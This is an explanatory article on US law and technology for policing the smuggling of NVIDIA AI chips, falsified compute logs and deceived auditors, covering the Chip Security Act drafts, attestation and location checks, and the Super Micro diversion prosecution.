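# Legal enforcement against tampering with AI chips and compute records

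## What tampering with an AI chip or a compute record means in law

Legal enforcement against tampering with AI chips and compute records uses criminal law, administrative penalties and rules of evidence against people who disable the safeguards on advanced AI processors or falsify records of what those processors did. The US company NVIDIA designs most of these processors, which train and run large AI models in data centres. A compute record is a log or document of what computing took place, on which chips, when and for whom.

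Governments care about AI chips and compute records for different reasons. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips to China. The restrictions are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and its detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, US prosecutors have accused China-linked rings of trying to smuggle more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA processors into China. Compute records matter because some legal duties depend on how much computing a developer used. For example, the EU AI Act imposes extra obligations for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level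 Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

### One operator, several possible offences

A hypothetical company runs a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur. The company holds 200 servers, each with eight NVIDIA chips, under a US export licence that names the building and requires the company to answer location checks and keep a usage log. In March, forty of the servers stop returning accurate replies to the checks. The log for those weeks shows all forty working for a Malaysian customer, but somebody has edited it. An auditor visits in May, and the site manager assures her that nothing has changed since delivery. The distributor that sold the servers noticed the odd replies in April and told nobody.

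At least five acts could lie behind this story, and they may fall under different laws.

Moving the chips is the most familiar of them. If the forty servers went to a buyer in China, that is diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Export law covers diversion whether or not the chips had a location feature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out who is liable. Foreign firms that resell controlled chips are liable because the EAR apply to the goods wherever they are. NVIDIA and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Warning signs in a transaction trigger a duty to inquire, and an exporter cannot escape that duty by choosing not to see them.

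Someone could alter the mechanism that answers location checks while the chips stay in their licensed racks. No unauthorized person would have the chips and nobody would have exported anything, but the harm is that BIS could no longer confirm this. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, US Representative Huizenga's August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, listed tampering separately from chips being in the wrong place or with the wrong user. Under laws already in force, it is much less clear that owners commit any offence by altering their own machines.

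Whether falsifying a record is itself a breach depends on whether the law required anyone to keep it. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rule in the EAR does not cover inventory logs, the lists of which chips sit where. Data centres with Data Center Validated End User status must keep such logs and report twice a year. Falsifying a log could therefore breach a rule at a data centre with this status, while at one without it, the same change could breach no rule until somebody shows the log to an inspector.

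Presenting false evidence is a separate act, and the penalty may depend on whether the lie is told to a BIS agent, a private auditor or the supplier's own staff. Avellar and Grunewald favour private auditors accredited by BIS, because BIS is short of people, but no accreditation system exists yet. Deceiving inspectors is a practical risk. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had inspectors look at non-working replicas.

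The distributor's silence is the hardest to charge, because an omission is an offence only where somebody had a duty to speak. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. It was still a bill in early December 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

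For most of these acts, a prosecutor must also prove a mental element, meaning a state of mind such as knowledge or wilfulness. The trace left on a chip may not be enough to prove it, because a botched software update can leave the same trace as a deliberate alteration.

### How the traces arise

An attestation record is a statement of a chip's identity and the state of its software, signed with a key held in the chip in response to a verifier's challenge. In the factory, the manufacturer fuses keys into the silicon of the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware (its built-in low-level software) each time it starts. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how the keys work in the networking switches of the company's GB200 racks, though not in the AI chips themselves. In the switches, only the component that makes a statement has access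 to the private key that signs it. NVIDIA supplies a chain of certificates for each key. Each certificate is a signed confirmation of the next key down, and the chain leads back to NVIDIA's own certificate authority, so a verifier who trusts that authority can follow the chain down to a single device.

To check a device, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The device computes a fingerprint of its software (a hash, which is a short number that changes if even one character of the input changes) and signs the fingerprint together with the random number. The verifier then tests the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprint with the values the manufacturer expects. Because the random number is new for each check, the operator cannot reuse a reply saved from before the software was altered. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes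 how the company publishes the expected values for each software release.

A failed check shows that the software on one identifiable device did not match the expected version when the check ran. It does not show who changed the software or why, and daily checks can place the change only to within a day. How much of this a US court would accept as proof is a separate question.

Location verification also times the chip's reply to a challenge. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the basic formula. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most D = 200 × T kilometres from the server that challenged it, where T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. Suppose a landmark server (a trusted server at a known place) in Singapore challenges the Kuala Lumpur servers, some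 300 km away, and receives a signed reply after 4 milliseconds. That is 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 400 km from Singapore, and any time it spent computing the reply means it is closer still. Southern China is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there. With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

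A quick reply can clear the operator of having moved a chip, but a slow or missing one proves very little alone, though it gives an investigator a reason to visit. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the landmark. That area includes a good part of China, but also the original building in Kuala Lumpur, where a slow network could have delayed the reply. Internet traffic also seldom travels in a straight line. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. A cautious verifier could calculate the limit from the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no cheat can beat. But chips that really are close to a landmark would then often reply too slowly to pass, perhaps in more than half of cases, judging by IAPS's rough trials.

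For the edited log the relevant device is a hash chain, a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. Write H for the hash function. The fingerprint of entry n is then

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

and entry n + 1 carries hₙ inside it. If somebody goes back and changes the customer's name in entry 812, the fingerprint of entry 812 changes, and it no longer matches the copy inside entry 813. To hide the edit the culprit has to recompute 813, then 814, and so on to the end of the log. Even that fails if an outsider holds a copy of any later fingerprint, because the recomputed chain will not reproduce it. A chain that never leaves the operator's own computers is accordingly weak evidence, and one whose latest fingerprint goes to a regulator every night is strong evidence of later edits. Neither helps if the entry was false when somebody first typed it.

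Ansari describes a more ambitious version that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed for AI training. Firmware on the chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model under training, hash it, and either store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later compare the developer's account of the training with the logs from a sample of chips.

### Leaving a trace and preventing the act

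All these techniques are tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector or verifier can detect. A tamper-resistant device is hard to interfere with, whether or not the attempt leaves a trace. A paper seal across a door, for example, shows that someone has opened it but does little to keep them out. Many designs aim to be both tamper-evident and tamper-resistant. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI chips, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, because no hardware can indefinitely resist tampering by a state that physically possesses it.

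The choice puts a load on the law. A broken seal costs the person who broke it nothing unless somebody looks at the seal and somebody can then impose a penalty. Suppose that tampering leaves a detectable trace 95 times in 100, that an inspector examines one site in ten, and that a sanction reaches one in five of the operators the inspector catches. The chance that tampering ends in a sanction is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or just under 2 per cent. Against a $5 million fine that is an expected loss of $95,000, a small sum to set against the resale of 320 restricted chips. Perfect engineering would raise the 2 per cent hardly at all, while twice as many inspections would double it. (The figures are invented, but BIS's actual position is not comfortable. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the bureau for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close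 its resource gap.)

Legal deterrence also depends on who is tampering. IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they mind being discovered. A large US company minds a great deal, so even a fairly weak mechanism will probably be enough. A shell company with something to hide will spend money on cheating but still wants to avoid getting caught. A hostile intelligence service does not mind being discovered. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about terrorist groups, which are indifferent to punishment, and powerful states, which can resist it. Legal deterrence mostly applies to the first two of IAPS's groups.

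Whether the Kuala Lumpur operator faces a real legal risk depends on four questions, which also apply to a lorry driver with a doctored tachograph or a state that cuts a nuclear seal. The first is what offence, if any, the operator has committed. The second is who has jurisdiction when the building is in Malaysia, the licence is American and the buyer may be Chinese. The third is what would prove the offence, given that a slow reply has innocent explanations. The fourth is what sanction would work against a company that may own nothing in the United States and have only future chip purchases to lose there. Enforcement needs a good answer to all four, because even conclusive attestation records are of little use against a manager whom no court can reach.

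### What current chips can do

NVIDIA sells attestation through a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in 2026. The service's software agent collects signed measurements from each chip, daily or on demand, and an NVIDIA server compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The service also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

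Location verification has moved quickly from proposal to product. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated tracking chips by reply times as highly feasible, on a timescale of two to four years. It also cast doubt on whether the H100's protection against a return to older firmware was secure enough, and raised the possibility that new chips might be necessary. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the location requirements in the Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, gave a different account in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). He said NVIDIA's people had told him privately that of course they could track the chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed the conversation.

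NVIDIA's own conduct is better evidence. In December 2025 it presented the service as optional, customer-installed and read-only, and said that its chips contained no tracking hardware and no kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that by November 2026 cloud companies in that region had to enrol to get official partner status, though NVIDIA still did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At that time the service covered more than 100,000 chips.

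Compute records are much further behind. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that chips that meter their own computing, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and built-in off-switches all still need research and development. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing the chip and its monitor in an enclosure that would wipe its signing key if anyone broke in, but nobody has built a production version. For now, regulators can get only the cloud provider's ordinary billing and usage records. The log in Kuala Lumpur is one of these records, and investigators have no signed record from the hardware to check it against.

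NVIDIA's new requirement is currently a condition that a supplier sets for its customers. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 3 December that the company had disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for a cloud provider that refuses the tool.

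## The Chip Security Act: a duty to report tampering

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would make a condition like NVIDIA's a legal requirement. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and most versions would also make companies report signs of tampering. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* in May 2025 with bipartisan support. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute, which replaces the bill's entire text. The action record in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

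By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. Eastland's sources described the changes to the bill as minimal, but negotiators had not released the wording, and the White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage. The best guides to the wording are therefore the March substitute and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June but the House may not have adopted.

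### From tracking chips to accounting for them

The May 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before it was exported, re-exported (shipped from one foreign country to another) or transferred within a foreign country. The bill allowed any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law.

Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' redraft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year. It also gave examples of a "chip security mechanism", which the May version had defined as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. The examples included timed replies to a landmark server, periodic audits at the customer's site, and periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters that none of its chips were missing.

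The March 2026 substitute dropped location from the main requirement. A chip instead needs a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. Rehman points out that Commerce may choose any of the listed mechanisms, so an inspection could replace a location check. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but the 2026 texts do not require a tag.

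This change also affects what counts as tampering. Tampering with a timed reply means interfering with the chip, its software or its messages, but someone can tamper with an audit by deceiving the auditor, without touching a chip. If the site manager in Kuala Lumpur knew his assurance to the auditor was false, he misled a chip security mechanism, in the bill's terms.

Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

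### What would trigger a report

The three 2025 texts put the reporting duty on anyone with a licence or other authorization to export, re-export or transfer covered chips. That person would have to promptly tell the head of BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with. The May bill defined tampering as "including efforts to disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent location verification mechanisms", and extended this to other chip security mechanisms. (To spoof a location check is to make a chip seem to be somewhere it is not.) The July draft added "falsify" to the list. The duty also covered failed attempts at tampering.

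The March substitute has a different trigger. Commerce's final rule must require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. Evidence of tampering is one example of such a failure. The June amendment keeps almost all of this wording but changes a rule that "includes" a reporting requirement to one that "may include" it. Commerce could therefore comply with the June text without ever requiring anyone to report tampering.

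| Version | Deadline for Commerce | What the mechanism must verify | Reporting of tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | Location | Compulsory for licence holders |
| July and August 2025 drafts | One year | Location | Compulsory for licence holders |
| March 2026 substitute | One year | No diversion to a destination of concern | Compulsory part of Commerce's rule |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | No diversion to a destination of concern | Optional part of Commerce's rule |

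The 2025 trigger gives companies a reason not to investigate, since a distributor that never collects location data will seldom obtain credible information that it would have to report. Under the 2026 trigger, a missing reply to a check is enough to require a report, so an operator gains little by switching the checks off.

The drawback of the 2026 trigger is false alarms. Suppose that suppliers check 100,000 chips a day and that, to use an invented rate, one in a thousand fails to respond for an innocent reason. BIS would receive 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, and hardly any would involve a smuggler. The allowance for repair time should prevent many of these reports, because network faults usually clear up. Suppliers would still report stolen servers, which do not come back online.

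Under the 2025 texts, the distributor's silence in the Kuala Lumpur case broke a duty only if the distributor held the licence itself and the odd replies amounted to credible information. Forty servers failing for weeks would probably meet that standard, though one slow reply probably would not. Under the 2026 texts, the failed checks would be enough, but the distributor would have a duty to report only if Commerce's rule covered it. The June amendment does not specify whom the rule must cover and requires Commerce to seek public comment on the question.

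The 2026 texts also narrow the duty to report servers that go to an unauthorized customer. If the forty servers had gone to such a customer elsewhere in Malaysia, the 2025 texts would have required a report. Under the 2026 texts, a check that placed the servers in Malaysia would confirm that they were not in China, and nobody would have to report them without evidence of tampering.

### The register and the later assessments

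Since its first version, the bill has let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". Commerce may also keep a register of each chip's location and current user. The drafters seem to have been unsure what they wanted from the register. Huizenga's August 2025 draft still contained the bracketed query "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

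The 2025 texts let Commerce demand information for the register only from licence holders. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. This includes NVIDIA, the distributor and very likely the building's security firm. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), found that the March text placed a similar duty on unlicensed firms. It expected these firms to have the information readily available, and the total cost to be below the $214 million annual threshold for costly federal mandates on business.

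A register would help prosecutors because it would hold dated claims by named companies, which an inspector could later compare with what is in the racks. An operator that sent Commerce a false entry would be giving a false answer to an official demand, which it would not be doing if it edited a log that stayed on its own computers. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory for this reason and because it could later help to verify a treaty.

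The bill also directs Commerce to study further mechanisms. The May 2025 version listed methods of preventing tampering, "workload verification methods" (ways of checking what a chip is computing) and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. Commerce would then have had two years to require whatever it found appropriate. By August 2025 the drafters had removed workload verification and the modification of illicit chips from the list. Workload verification was the bill's one direct link to compute records, so the later versions deal almost entirely with where chips are and who has them, rather than what they do.

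Under the June amendment, Commerce would start an initial study immediately and report to Congress within 210 days. Assessments of possible enhancements would begin in the second year, and Commerce could choose whether to require any of them. Rehman calculates that in the worst case, better mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

Every version from May 2025 to June 2026 that sets out the assessment in full also requires an estimate of the cost of tampering with chips at scale. The estimate would show how much the law must add to deter tampering. If defeating the mechanism cost $1,000 a chip, tampering with the 320 chips in Kuala Lumpur would cost $320,000, and the expected fine of $95,000 from the earlier example would raise that by less than a third. If it cost $10 a chip, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from the law.

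### Whether tampering is an offence

Neither the 2025 texts nor the June 2026 amendment forbids tampering. The reporting clause that Rehman quotes from the March substitute also treats tampering as something to report. These provisions direct and empower Commerce, so a private company can break the law only after Commerce has turned them into a regulation, an order or a licence condition.

The 2025 texts also contained no penalty for a licence holder who failed to report, but existing law could fill this gap. ECRA already provides civil penalties for breaching the rules, orders and licences that BIS issues under it, and criminal penalties for wilful violations. If Commerce put the reporting duty into the EAR or into each licence, a company that ignored it would violate ECRA even without a new penalty clause.

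The reply depends on how Commerce drafts the rule. The May 2025 bill would have created a separate statute that took definitions from ECRA but did not amend it. A company accused of breaking a rule issued only under the new statute could have argued that ECRA's penalties did not apply. The June amendment removes that argument, because any breach of the section, or of a regulation, order or licence issued under it, "shall be deemed a violation" of ECRA. When CBO assessed the March text, it also expected violators to face penalties under existing export law, though it expected this to affect very few additional people and companies.

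The June wording supplies a sanction, but what it punishes depends on the rule Commerce writes. Suppose that an engineer in Kuala Lumpur altered the forty servers on his employer's orders, and that Commerce's rule contained only a duty to report. The alteration itself would not break the rule, but if the rule covered the operator, the operator would violate it by failing to report its own tampering. That might help prosecutors, who could charge the company without proving which employee made the change, though they would still have to prove that the company knew. Commerce could address tampering more directly by writing into every licence that the holder must not disable the mechanism. The June text allows this but does not require it. Computer-crime law is not an easy substitute, because it mainly covers people who get into machines without permission.

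The 2025 versions of the bill would require the holder of a chip's export authorization to report tampering, although press reports tend to describe this as a duty on chipmakers. NVIDIA would have to report only on chips for which it held the authorization. If a server builder exported the finished machines under its own licence, the builder would have to report instead. Firms that only manufacture chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan, are exempt from the mechanism requirements. A foreign owner would have to report if it held an authorization itself, or if Commerce's rule or a licence condition covered it. A second-hand buyer in Malaysia might have no reporting duty, though the ordinary rules against diversion would still apply to the chips.

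The June amendment also excludes chips inside the United States. A smuggler who buys servers in Texas and ships them abroad under a false description may therefore get chips that never had a security mechanism.

The bill's technical standard, "feasible and appropriate", is also open to criticism because it sets no minimum, and some ways of locating a device are much easier to defeat than others. Timed replies signed with a key in the chip are generally harder to fake than a satellite position or an internet address. Congress could have made timed replies the default and allowed exceptions for good reason. It took a similar approach in the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, which ordered a federal standards agency to set minimum security requirements for the internet-connected devices that government agencies use.

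Supporters can answer that a court would apply Commerce's detailed rule rather than the statute's general wording. The June amendment calls for a proposed rule within 270 days and a final one within a year. This argument is a good answer to companies that say they cannot tell what the law requires, but Commerce could still choose a weak mechanism or set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive the requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

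Funding enforcement is the harder problem, and penalties would not solve it. CBO estimated that BIS would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the March text, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each and $12 million in total by 2031. Congress would have to appropriate that money separately. CBO expected the work to include writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but did not mention visits to data centres.

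The effect on deterrence could still be large. In the earlier example, an inspector examined one site in ten, and tampering led to a sanction just under 2 per cent of the time. If companies reported half of all detectable traces to BIS, the chance of a sanction would rise to 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.2), and the expected loss on a $5 million fine would rise from $95,000 to $475,000. But this assumes that BIS could still impose a sanction in one case out of five with five times as many cases, and ten new employees may be too few for that.

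### Security objections and kill switches

The bill's opponents argue that a compulsory mechanism could make chips less secure. Any extra function that communicates with the outside world gives attackers another target. Location data could reveal where a government or a defence company keeps its computers, and a central register would collect such data in one place. Officials might also trust a location check that a well-funded adversary had learned to spoof.

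The most heated argument is about kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. An attacker who gained control of one could shut down lawfully purchased chips. The May 2025 bill required a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, which would include remote shutdown, but it did not require a kill switch.

In July 2025 the drafters added a clause that has stayed in the later drafts and the June amendment. Under this clause, the Act does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area. The clause also covers mechanisms that undermine the chip's cybersecurity, which the June amendment changed to "meaningfully" undermine. The July draft also ruled out any mandate for hardware-based location verification. The June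 amendment narrowed this to mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, which leaves room for software that uses keys already in the chip.

This clause is weaker than a ban because it limits only what the Chip Security Act tells Commerce to do. Another part of the same list preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under ECRA and other laws. Foreign customers who worry about a remote shutdown can therefore be sure only that this Act does not call for one.

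Supporters have better answers on the other points. A timed reply need not reveal an exact address. Commerce must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops later mechanisms, and its proposed rule must allow for countries whose laws restrict the movement of data. Brian Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the March text. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he argued that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. According to the May 2025 bill, better checks might also benefit foreign buyers by letting Washington relax its controls and approve larger shipments to more countries.

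NVIDIA's own software is evidence that a location check does not need a kill switch. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence could not disable the chips it located. The objection to kill switches is therefore a weak argument against the current versions of the bill. The concern about a central register is more serious, because the register would be valuable to an intelligence service even if nobody could turn off the chips. The drawback of leaving out a kill switch is that a diverted chip keeps working after a failed check, and only someone with legal or commercial power over its owner can do anything about it.

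### NVIDIA's contracts compared with a statute

NVIDIA announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026, while Congress was still negotiating the bill. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear privately before House members the next day and publicly before a Senate committee on 3 December. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reported that the company gave no starting date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits. According to Udinmwen, NVIDIA also promised physical inspections after delivery and a chief compliance officer who will report to Huang.

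The requirement fixes an obvious flaw in the original service, which let operators decline the software. Jacobs doubted that the software would do much against smuggling while it was optional.

Even without an announced penalty, a supplier can refuse the next order or withdraw official partner status, which Tom's Hardware reports brings preferred access to scarce chips. Depending on the contract, it might also be able to end support or claim damages. These remedies do not require a criminal trial or proof of wilfulness, and a cancelled delivery may affect a company in Malaysia that could ignore a US indictment. Businesses can also act while the authorities are still investigating. In April 2026, a Malaysian landlord ended its data-centre contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies diverting chips, before the investigation had finished.

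Contracts have limits that a statute would not. NVIDIA's terms bind only the companies that agree to them, which may not include later buyers. NVIDIA also loses revenue whenever it cuts off a customer, so it has a reason to accept a doubtful explanation. It cannot search a building, compel a witness to testify or send anyone to prison. An operator that already has all the chips it wants, and plans to close down after selling them, has little to fear from losing its place in the queue for new chips. BIS, by contrast, can cut a company off from US-controlled goods from any supplier, and prosecutors can charge the individuals behind a company even after it has closed.

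The two work best together, because the contract produces information that the statute could require someone to report. Suppose the Kuala Lumpur operator runs the software and NVIDIA sees forty servers fail their checks in March. If Congress enacts the June wording and Commerce uses its option to write a reporting duty that covers NVIDIA, the company would have to tell BIS once the repair period ended. Staying silent after that would violate ECRA. If Commerce doesn't use the option, BIS may not learn of the failures until it audits the building or somebody volunteers the information.

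## The Super Micro prosecution: deceiving auditors under existing export law

While Congress was debating the Chip Security Act, federal prosecutors in Manhattan used existing laws against people who had allegedly deceived auditors about AI chips. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

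Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sun had made a deal with prosecutors and that a judge would sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and as of October Chang had not appeared in court. Sun's plea settles only his own guilt, so the account that follows is still only alleged against Liaw and Chang.

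### The alleged route and the staged warehouses

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the court papers) to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to export the servers to China.

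Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports tend to give this as the value diverted, but prosecutors gave a figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in a second version of the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. That is probably too low, because $510 million would buy more than a thousand servers even at $500,000 each.

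As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a 2026 summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reported that, according to the indictment, Sun supplied photos and videos of staged servers to an auditor who was off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

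The staged servers were "dummies", or non-working replicas. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of them where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones, and they have released photographs from a warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. Some of the dummies were used again in December for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspectors arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. AsiaOne reported a further allegation that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

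Nobody in this account interfered with a chip. The alleged deception involved manipulating labels, leases and an auditor's willingness to look. Stickers can be removed with warm air. A signed challenge of the kind described earlier would have been much harder to satisfy, because a replica with no working chip cannot sign anything. An auditor who insisted on switching on a random sample of servers and had a list of the keys in the shipment should have found the dummies within about an hour. Attestation would not have helped if the auditor never entered the building.

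The case partly supports the conclusion in the title of FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), since two of the men who allegedly undermined the audits held senior positions at the audited company. But to get past the company's checks, the alleged conspirators had to create false leases and thousands of replicas, which prosecutors can now show to a jury. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case from March 2026, in which three people allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The seller and the chipmaker checked who the end user was, and the sale never went through.

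### What prosecutors have to prove

All three charges in the March indictment are for conspiracy. Prosecutors therefore need to prove an agreement to break the law, but they do not have to trace every server to a rack in China. Conspiracy law also allowed them to charge the three people in the Thai case, who never received any chips.

| Charge | What the defendants must have agreed to do | Main allegations | Maximum prison term |
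| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy to violate ECRA | Wilfully export or re-export controlled servers without a licence | Orders through Company-1, onward shipment to China, no licence | 20 years |
| Conspiracy to smuggle goods from the United States | Send goods out of the country, knowing that this was against the law | US-assembled servers shipped through Taiwan in the name of a false end user | 5 years |
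| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Obstruct the work of a government agency by deceit | False end-user records, dummy servers and moved labels | 5 years |

The ECRA charge is about moving goods. Shipping US-controlled servers from Southeast Asia to China is a re-export, which needs a licence even though the servers left the United States long before. Prosecutors must also prove wilfulness, which in practice means that a defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. The deception is useful evidence of this, because a salesman who believed he could legally sell H200 chips to China would have had no reason to hide the customer or send the goods in plain boxes.

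Smuggling law also concerns movement, but only out of the United States. The servers went first to Taiwan, where an ordinary customer could lawfully have received them. However, the EAR's restrictions depend on an item's ultimate destination, so if the defendants already meant the servers for China, the shipment to Taiwan was itself part of an illegal export. The smuggling charge doesn't cover servers that Super Micro assembled outside the United States unless they passed through the country, though ECRA can still apply to them.

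Only the charge of defrauding the United States rests mainly on deception, and it does not require the government to have lost money. Since the 1920s the Supreme Court has read this offence to include interfering with an agency's lawful work by deceit or trickery, which for Commerce includes checking where exported servers have gone. The December inspection fits the charge well because a Commerce officer inspected the dummies. The August audit is a weaker fit because it was Super Micro's own auditors who were deceived. For the audit to support the charge, prosecutors would need to show that the defendants also meant to keep the truth from the government, for example because they knew an honest audit would lead to a report or a refused licence.

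Sun also pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct justice, which was not among the charges in March. The press reports of his plea do not explain what conduct that charge covers.

Suppose the forty servers in Kuala Lumpur never left the building, and the site manager lied to the auditor only to hide a broken location check. Without an unlicensed export or transfer, prosecutors could not use the charges about moving goods in the same way. They could still allege a conspiracy to defraud the United States, but they would have to show that at least two people agreed on the lie and that the private auditor was linked to the work of BIS. ECRA also forbids false statements made to Commerce "indirectly through any other person", which could cover lies to a private auditor whose findings go to BIS. If the manager acted alone and the auditor reported only to NVIDIA, the lie would be difficult to charge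 under any of these provisions.

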